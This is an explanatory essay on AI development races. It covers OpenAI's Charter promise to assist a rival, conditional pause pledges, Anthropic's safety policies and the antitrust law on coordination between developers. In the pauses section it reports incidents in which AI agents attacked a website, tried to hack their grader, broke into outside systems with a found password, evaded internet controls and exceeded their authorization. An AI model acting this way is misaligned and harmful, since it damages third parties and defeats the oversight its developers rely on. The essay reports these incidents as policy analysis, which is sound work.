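| Value-aligned | Anthropic's ownership, stated mission and public conduct, such as its dispute with the US government | Which values count, and whether Anthropic's are close enough |
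| Safety-conscious | Published test results, known accidents and delayed releases | How much care is enough |
| Close to AGI | How well released models perform at particular kinds of work | Whether this amounts to most economically valuable work |
| Closer than OpenAI | Which company's released models score higher | How OpenAI's unreleased models compare |
| Better-than-even chance within two years | Public forecasts | OpenAI's own forecast, and whether to use this trigger at all |

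Of the promise's conditions, outsiders were learning most about safety. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company's first year under its agreement with California, records that the state's Attorney General was investigating the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked an outside website. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced that the outside organizations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. But evidence about OpenAI's own safety does not settle whether a rival is safety-conscious. Outsiders would need similar access to Anthropic to judge that.

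That autumn, OpenAI ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, which might leave Anthropic more room for its own reported plans to do so (Curry (2026), in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay*). OpenAI may have given up a competitive advantage, but the decision did not stop its AI development or give Anthropic any help. It did mean that OpenAI would go longer without public shareholders, who would be another group with a reason to oppose keeping its promise to stop competing.

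If OpenAI had stepped aside for Anthropic, other developers, including Google and Meta, would still have been in the race. By moving fast, they could undo much of what the careful project achieved, so the case for the clause is weaker than it would be with only two competitors. The case is strongest if OpenAI's help would give the careful project a clear lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes more care as its lead grows, so two developers that pooled their work could take more care than either could alone, provided the combined project used its lead for that purpose.

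### What became of the promise

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles without the promise. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In the closest passage, OpenAI expects that it will at times need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the old clause, since it covers governments and does not depend on who is ahead, but it is much weaker because it replaces a commitment to assist with an expectation of collaborating. The new statement also contains no promise to stop competing and no trigger.

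Desmarais pointed out that the April principles omit the promise, under a heading announcing that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter, and a copy of the Charter page from 16 August 2026 still contains the whole clause. In a policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five April principles. OpenAI therefore had two public statements of principle at once, and only the older one contained the promise. Altman wrote in the April statement that OpenAI would be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not explain there why the statement leaves out the clause.

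There is a serious argument for leaving the promise out. Altman holds that a few companies should not control superintelligence and that as many people as possible should have access to powerful AI. If OpenAI stepped aside, it would concentrate power in whichever project it assisted. The promise also dates from when OpenAI was a small laboratory, and it does not cover a situation in which several companies are close to AGI at once. A company that took this view could say so and withdraw the clause, so that its rivals and the public would at least know the promise no longer applied.

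Not For Private Gain, a campaign that supports the clause, argues that the clause treats building AGI and making sure that AGI is safe and benefits everyone as separate aims, because OpenAI could sometimes serve the second only by giving up the first. In November 2025 the campaign asked OpenAI to disclose how it would carry out the promise, but the April principles did not explain this.

Musk's lawsuit was unlikely to test the promise, because none of the remedies he sought would have made OpenAI assist a rival. He asked the court to award about $150 billion in damages to an OpenAI nonprofit, return the company to nonprofit status, and remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to DW. The 2026 trial did cover the wider question of whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. Toner testified that the mission had been "deeply related" to safety and that safety had lost priority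 as the for-profit business developed, Courthouse News reported.

### Who could enforce it

The clause had some contractual support until OpenAI's restructuring. Not For Private Gain noted in a May 2025 letter that the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company put the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit.

The new company is a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must consider the public as well as shareholders but generally decide how to weigh the two. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI made a series of commitments, including the Charter. A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

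The two states describe that concession differently. OpenAI's agreement with California commits the company to publishing the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment to use those principles. Neither document mentions stopping competition or assisting a rival. Not For Private Gain concluded that the clause would be legally binding only if OpenAI put it in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document, which it had not done.

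The attorneys general of California and Delaware are therefore the most likely enforcers. Under the California agreement, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. Delaware's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. A rival such as Anthropic is not a party to either arrangement and would have no obvious way to sue for the promised help.

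Even an attorney general would have a weak case for making OpenAI assist anybody. A court can hardly order a company to carry out agreements that nobody has written, or overrule its private forecast of a rival's progress. An attorney general could act more easily if OpenAI stopped publishing the Charter, because the commitment to publish it is plain. It is less clear what would happen if OpenAI kept the Charter online but rewrote the clause. The California agreement requires advance notice of a change to the company's mission, but its list of changes that need notice does not include changes to the Charter.

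The safety rules provide a narrower legal route. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. If stepping aside counts as a safety issue, they could not refuse just because it would cost investors money. The nonprofit's safety committee can also halt a model's release, which would fulfill part of the promise to stop competing, but its listed powers do not include giving staff or weights to a rival. Much depends on how independent the committee and the board are. *OpenAI Report Card* points out that by October 2026, all but two of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. One of the two exceptions was Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who joined in September.

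### What a usable version would need

A usable version of the promise would start from an observable trigger. For example, it might apply when a rival's system can do 60 percent of a fixed set of paid tasks without help and OpenAI's best system has been at least 10 percentage points behind in two rounds of tests. Lowering the 60 percent threshold would leave more time to help but cause more false alarms. Testers would have to keep some tasks secret so that developers could not train for them. The promise should also specify which project gets the help if two qualify.

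An outside judge would then have to apply the trigger and the safety condition. The embedded assessors that OpenAI announced in November 2026 are a possible model, because their protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The judge would need the same access to both companies, a deadline, and the right to publish findings even if either company objected. "Value-aligned" would have to be defined by a short list of facts, such as who controls the project and whether it has accepted outside inspection. Otherwise OpenAI could reject any rival on grounds that nobody could check.

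The promise should specify in advance what help OpenAI would give. OpenAI could commit to ending training runs above a stated size, lending a stated number of safety researchers and sharing its safety research within 30 days. Sharing weights and merging could wait until there had been time to get permission. The help should stop if the judge found that the other project had cut its own safety work. Microsoft and the largest investors would have to consent beforehand, and they are more likely to agree while nobody knows which company will be ahead. A promise with no budget, no responsible official and no consent from the main investors has probably already failed, even if no rival has come close to triggering it.

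The promise would also need a penalty for refusing to step aside. In the invented race, the developer that steps aside gives up 17.5, so without compensation the expected penalty has to be larger than that. OpenAI could put the promise into its certificate of incorporation and agree to transfer shares to the nonprofit if it broke the promise. But if a severe penalty forces a developer that falls behind to leave the race, developers have one more reason to race hard while they can and to exaggerate their progress. A guaranteed share of the winner's profits reduces that danger because it makes second place worth more. With a share of about 18 percent in the invented race, even a small penalty would make stepping aside the better choice.

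## Slowing down alone or on condition that rivals do

A developer that slows down keeps competing, so it gives up less than one that steps aside for a rival. It can slow down regardless of what its rivals do, or promise to slow down only if they do too. In 2023 Anthropic made a promise that did not depend on its rivals, but by the middle of 2026 it was offering only conditional ones. Developers did slow down several times in 2026, mostly because something had gone wrong.

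### What a condition changes

In the hypothetical race, a developer that slows down alone against a fast rival loses 20.5. Pledging to slow down only if the rival does too reduces this loss, because the developer can speed up again when it finds the rival cheating. If it has a 50% chance of finding out in time, its expected loss is halved.

The condition also gives the rival a reason to be careful, since the rival no longer gains from cheating once the chance of timely detection exceeds about 15 percent. Getting everyone to start may be harder. If a pledge takes effect only when four rivals all slow down, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of doing so, the pledge has a 41 percent chance of taking effect.

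RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, used numbers to argue against stopping alone in a reply to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose a company believes that AI has about an 80 percent chance of turning out well if the company builds it quickly, but only 60 percent if a rival does. By that estimate, leaving the race would make a good outcome less likely. But as Felstead noted, each developer may think itself the careful one. The comparison is also between racing and stopping altogether, and a delay of a few weeks may not change who wins.

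### The terms of a pledge

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes an early form of conditional pause. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and other developers learn of the result and pause related work. They analyse the capability, add precautions, and resume only when they reach set safety thresholds. Because the others pause too, a developer that tests thoroughly does not fall behind by finding a danger. But a developer that is already behind could also gain by reporting one.

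Whoever designs a slowdown must first choose what triggers it. An accident is hard to dispute but comes late. A failed test comes earlier, though the developer usually chooses the test. A capability threshold can be reached before any danger appears, but rivals need a measure they all accept. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, alongside other tests. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

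A developer that slows down must also choose what to stop. It can delay pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. It can also stop later training, hold back a finished model from sale, or keep its own researchers from using the model. Delaying release protects the public from misuse, but the developer can still use the model to build a better one. A developer could also keep a promise to pause pretraining and still improve its models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that companies were already turning to other ways of raising capability, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

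The pledge also needs an end condition. A fixed date is easy to check but may arrive before the safety work is done. A safety standard fits the purpose better, but somebody has to judge whether the developer has met it.

Anthropic decided internally to delay Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Its safety staff had warned Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that people might use the model to create biological weapons, according to a Bloomberg account relayed in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Amodei ordered more tests, even though rivals were hurrying out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it only days late. Amodei called the decision to delay painful.

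### How competition changed the pledges

The rules behind that delay came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. A level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge. The first version also committed Anthropic to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, regardless of what rivals did. The technology blog Tech Trenches recounts this commitment in *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

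Anthropic first loosened a smaller promise, made in 2023, to define level 4 before it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025, its policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for level 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for level 4.

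One argument for letting companies revise such promises comes from Karnofsky (2024), who in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* compares them to early versions of a product, which companies release before they are polished and then improve. If companies waited for mature science before committing to anything, they might wait for decades. He suggests that critics ask how often a company revises its policy and whether it eventually answers the questions it left open. This defence works well for changes to how a company tests its models, but less well for removing the promise to stop.

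In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, to let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would publicly announce any such adjustment.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its 2023 pause commitment from its safety policy. Version 3.0 relies instead on published roadmaps of safety goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress against them. According to Tech Trenches, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would still delay a dangerous model, but only while it believed it had a significant lead.

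Kaplan's reasoning fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team takes more care as its lead grows. But it also makes the commitment weakest when the race is close, which is the most dangerous case in that model. Anthropic judges the size of its own lead, so outsiders can hardly tell whether the condition holds. If every developer adopted terms like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, the least careful company could lower the standard for all of them.

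Anthropic put the condition more positively in June 2026, when it wrote that it would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking governments to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that regulation within one country may be a better place to start, since it would not have to wait for an international agreement.

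### Pauses after accidents and failed tests

While the companies debated conditions for slowing down, an accident forced OpenAI to stop some of its work. In July 2026, its agents attacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. For two weeks, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

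On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organizations. It discovered the break-ins after reviewing 141,000 test runs (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). An error had left a test environment connected to the internet. In one case, a model working on an impossible task found a stored password and used it to take control of another organization's system, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning.

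OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had evaded internet controls and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

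On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

| When, in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | The model's own dangers |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face |
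| August | Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Break-ins by its own models |
| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Agents that evaded controls or probed government sites |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed internal tests |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard that it set itself |

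A pause after an accident is weak evidence of how a company will behave in a race when nothing has gone wrong, because after an accident the company also has to think about regulators, lawsuits and the next failure. Stopping may then be in its own interest whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because the company gave up a planned release after a test rather than after a break-in. So is Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos. In October, Amodei wrote on X that this decision had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

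None of these pauses required a rival to do anything. OpenAI complained about this in its statement of 30 November, writing that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that the company increasingly made such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

Amodei proposed a way for rivals to slow down together in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026. One reason he gave for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation of models. The other was his fear that this process, recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

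Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Few people were harmed, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This is his judgement, and in the essay's case for pacing he did not base the timeframe on a measured trend.

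Amodei's version of pacing would not halt training, and outside evaluators would confirm that developers had taken enough time to make their models safe. He proposed three steps:

- Each developer gives embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
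- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first of these, so the essay did not oblige the company to slow down.

In the essay, Amodei also argues that the pause campaigners called for in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have such behaviour to study. He believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The value of pacing therefore depends on how developers use the time, and a pledge could require them to state this in advance.

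According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the proposal. Altman also promised to admit embedded evaluators. In Alberto's account, none of the three committed to slowing down. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The technology analyst Ben Thompson considered it unrealistic and mostly a bid for political control of AI.

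A promise that depends on all of these parties acting might never take effect. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would admit the evaluators but would not pace its development unless the whole industry did. He also noted that using AI to build better AI was central to the company's business plan, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

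### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Anthropic went a little further than Mowshowitz had predicted, announcing that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei made the announcement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which mainly sets out principles for legislation. He said Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

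Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's findings give this some support. After working inside Anthropic from August to October, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At those rates, stopping completely for six weeks would lose as much progress as stopping for 8 to 18 weeks would have a year before. But Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and made up for some of the delay, as Amodei acknowledged in a note described in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

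The same article reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to work on safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following. This might matter more than the six-week delay, because a developer can make up lost time once training starts, whereas staff who stay in safety work no longer help improve capabilities.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement, which delaying a model's release does not address.

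The rule probably slows development only slightly. If Anthropic trained such a model every two months, its capability researchers would go without the newest one for about a quarter of the time, but they could keep using the previous one. The wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier developer. The rule could still be a useful rehearsal, since it would show whether a company can separate capability research from safety research in practice.

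The six-week delay is only weakly aimed at competition. Its stated purpose is to give Anthropic time to improve its security and alignment, so it might achieve nothing if neither improved. It would change the race only if rivals slowed down too, or if it made them more willing to trust Anthropic in a later agreement. RogerDearnaley observed that OpenAI had lost about the same amount of time that autumn because of its safety problems. If so, Anthropic may have lost little time relative to its closest rival.

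### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the delay happened, because outsiders never saw the original November date, they will not see when pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that the delay could make no difference, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and need the time and computing power for their later training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably come forward if such a public announcement were false.

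Some evidence predates the essay. On 26 October, Anthropic filed a prospectus for its public share sale. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) disclosed, among the risks to investors, that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". It also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. A company is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something.

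The filing supports only part of the later announcement. NDTV reports that the filing attributed the delay to protecting model weights and other intellectual property from theft, while Amodei's essay added alignment as a reason. Preventing theft is in a company's commercial interest, so the prospectus is better evidence that Anthropic delayed its training than that it sacrificed anything for public safety. The prospectus also carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged its accuracy or adequacy.

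Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding the company, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

Investors who objected would have trouble ending the delay by a vote, because a company that the founders control holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust intended to be financially disinterested can elect most of the board. The same arrangement leaves the founders free to end the delay early.

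The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because it depends on where Anthropic draws the line between capability and safety research. Tech Trenches points out that the essay has no provision for recording which projects use a new model, or for publishing the record. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

Anthropic could answer much of this criticism with little effort. Before a delay begins, a developer can tell an outside evaluator when it plans to start training, how much computing power it has reserved and what standard it wants to reach. The evaluator can then check the computing records and publish the date on which training started. For the 14-day rule, it can inspect a log of every project that used the new model. A pledge deserves suspicion if the developer announces the original date only after it has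 passed, or if it counts more and more projects as safety research.

### Whether good practice spreads

A pledge by one company might still change the race if rivals copied it. Amodei calls this the "race to the top", and it is his main justification for building frontier models. He means that one company shows a responsible practice is workable and rivals adopt it because they compete for the same staff and customers, not that careful developers should hurry to finish first. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it after a few candidates do so. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the practice reduces the careful company's exposure, because it wins recruits even if no rival follows.

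Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's commitments. After Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, other leading developers released their own versions, according to Obsolete. OpenAI matched the commitment to embedded evaluators soon after the September essay. On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI called for shared safety standards and limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, though Diario TI notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify a verifier, a first limit or a penalty.

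The promise to pause regardless of what rivals did has a worse record. Anthropic dropped it after two and a half years, citing its competitors as the reason. By early December no rival had announced a matching delay or waiting period, but they had only had a few days to respond. Written policies and access for evaluators spread most easily, and neither slows a developer much. One would expect this from Amodei's account of recruitment, since job candidates can read a policy but cannot see when a training run starts.

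Critics argue that Anthropic's example also encourages the race. The commentator Liron Shapira said in a debate that a safety-minded company building AI "makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (quoted in Albergotti, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, 2025). Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice, and he thinks even the best current practice is far from adequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could mislead rivals about what attracts staff.

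Amodei accepts that being ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He argues that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and that AI would be more dangerous if the company did not exist. This is hard to test because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic. But he also says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could let a rival get somewhat ahead and keep part of its influence, while doing less to speed up the field.

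## What competition law lets rival developers agree on

Developers that want to slow down together usually have to agree to do so, and because they are competitors, competition law applies to their agreement. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover almost any business deal, so courts have worked out which agreements between competitors do harm. Sharing warnings about hackers rarely raises legal problems, but a joint promise to stop building better models may well be illegal, even if everyone who makes it wants to prevent a disaster.

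### What counts as an agreement

Companies can violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act only by acting together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that a developer that pauses entirely by its own choice has not entered into a contract or conspiracy.

Companies that behave alike have not necessarily agreed to do so. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company might have had its own reasons for staying in its territory.

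Courts can infer an agreement that was never written down or signed. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of two cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, named all of them as recipients, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them without proof that they had discussed it with each other. By the same reasoning, a developer takes a greater legal risk by inviting named rivals to slow down with it than by announcing its own pause.

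### Two ways to judge an agreement

Once a plaintiff has shown that competitors made an agreement, the court chooses how to judge it. Under the per se rule, the court finds the agreement illegal without considering any justification. Courts reserve this rule for a few kinds of agreement that almost always harm customers, mainly those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. If two developers agreed to keep the price of their safest models high enough to pay for safety research, they would be fixing prices, and the purpose of the agreement would not be a defense.

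Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They occasionally use a shortened version, called a quick look, when anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see that an arrangement would hurt customers.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can both bring civil cases against developers, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue too, and a private plaintiff who wins collects three times the loss. As an invented example, suppose developers agreed to a six-month pause that made 50 million subscriptions, at $20 a month each, worth 5 percent less. The subscribers would have lost $300 million, and if they sued and won, the companies would owe $900 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from one company, which could not make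 the others pay their share. Because of this risk, a company's lawyers might advise against an agreement that would probably survive in court.

### Whether safety can justify an agreement

The main obstacle to a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, and defended the ban by arguing that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and said that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

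Without denying that safety matters, the Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition generally gives better results, and that only Congress could decide otherwise for a particular industry. Under the rule of reason, a company therefore has to show that an agreement improves competition, perhaps by producing a better product, and not that the public is better off with less competition. Developers can argue that testing models together gives customers more reliable ones, but it is harder to argue that customers benefit from an agreement not to sell a model.

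The best reply is the ancillary restraints doctrine. It lets courts apply the more lenient rule of reason to a restriction that would be illegal on its own, if the restriction is a reasonable part of a useful joint project. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City* (1985), two retailers planned to share a building, and each promised not to sell some of the other's goods there. A federal appeals court applied the rule of reason because the retailers might never have built the store without these promises. In a passage Felstead quotes, the judge wrote that the rule of reason is the norm when "cooperation contributes to productivity through integration of efforts".

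Two developers could use this argument if they were jointly testing whether an unreleased model could help someone make biological weapons. They might agree not to release the model until the tests were finished, because the restriction would support the tests and end when they did. A promise not to train any larger model for a year would be much harder to defend as part of the same project. Anyone designing an agreement to fit the doctrine should therefore start with joint work that is worth doing for its own sake, and restrict the companies only as far as that work requires.

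The doctrine also guarantees only that a court will consider the justifications for an agreement before deciding whether it is legal. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that college sports teams must agree on some rules to hold games at all. It therefore applied the rule of reason to the teams' limits on televised football, but still struck them down.

Felstead suggests that courts might be more sympathetic to AI developers than they were to engineers, because AI's risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. But no law requires judges to make this distinction, and a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out whether they do.

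### Sharing information about threats

Sharing warnings is the safest form of collaboration. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members voluntarily share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one member discovers a new way to bypass a model's safeguards, for example, it can tell the others before attackers use the method against them. The Forum has published very few details of how this works, as Felstead notes, so outsiders can't tell how often members share information.

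Threat sharing carries little legal risk because the members can all still build and sell what they like. The American law firm Vinson & Elkins considers it lawful under the rule of reason, according to *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), a column on the website of the legal directory Legal 500. But a warning can contain commercial secrets. A developer that reports a dangerous ability in "the model we release in March" also tells its rivals when the model is coming out. Rivals could time their own releases around that date, and a plaintiff could later use the message as evidence of a wider agreement.

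The Forum's staff could reduce this risk by removing release dates, prices and training plans from the warnings before passing them on. The exchange has gone wrong if the messages start to concern companies' plans instead of attackers' current activity.

Warnings can reduce harm, but they do little to change a race between developers. They save each company some duplicated work, so being careful takes slightly less effort, but a developer that receives a warning can still ignore it.

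### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They switched off some external safeguards, such as filters, for the tests and published the results in August.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, so each received criticism from a rival with no incentive to be lenient. In Anthropic's simulations, OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful projects, including biological weapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, in up to 70 percent of cases on one set of tests. OpenAI's models answered more of the questions but also made more mistakes.

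The main limitation, as Felstead points out, is that the companies tested only models that were already public. Such tests could not stop a dangerous release or show either company whether the other was cutting tests on its next model. A single exchange is also weak evidence of how either would behave in a close race.

Testing only released models kept the legal risk low, because any customer could already use them. If the companies tested each other's unreleased models, the testers would learn how capable a rival's next product was, and their employer might speed up its own in response. The companies could avoid this by having an outside evaluator run the tests, or by forbidding the testers to tell their colleagues what they learned. In the models of AI races by Armstrong and others, knowing a rival's capability can make a close race more dangerous, so either precaution could improve safety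 as well as reduce legal risk.

The legal risk rises again if the companies promise not to release a model that fails the tests. They would then need to show that the promise was ancillary to the testing. Each could avoid this by deciding alone how to respond to the results, but then neither could be sure that the other would act on a bad one.

### Giving selected companies early access

A developer with a dangerous model can also let a limited group use it first. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access. They were all to use the model to fix their own systems before attackers had anything similar.

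American suppliers can generally choose their customers, so Anthropic could decide alone to withhold Mythos from everyone else. Its arrangement with Apple, for example, was between a supplier and a user of its product. Google is a harder case because it is also a rival developer. If Anthropic and Google used the project to agree when each would release models with similar abilities, they would be coordinating as competitors.

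The other danger is that members of such a group shut out their competitors. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against a news agency whose members could make it difficult for rival newspapers to join. A security company that can't use the best available model might be similarly disadvantaged. To lower the risk, the developer should publish the conditions for joining, apply them itself and give existing members no veto. A project deserves suspicion if it admits large customers quickly while their equally secure competitors wait for months.

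Early access may slightly reduce the pressure to race, since a developer can put a model to some use without releasing it to everyone. It does not stop a rival from releasing an equally dangerous model to the public.

### Agreeing on common standards

Competitors in many industries agree on technical standards, and courts usually judge these agreements under the rule of reason. AI developers could agree on which tests a model must pass before release, or on how to protect model weights from theft. Such agreements would aim to set a minimum level of safety, and each company would still decide how far to exceed it.

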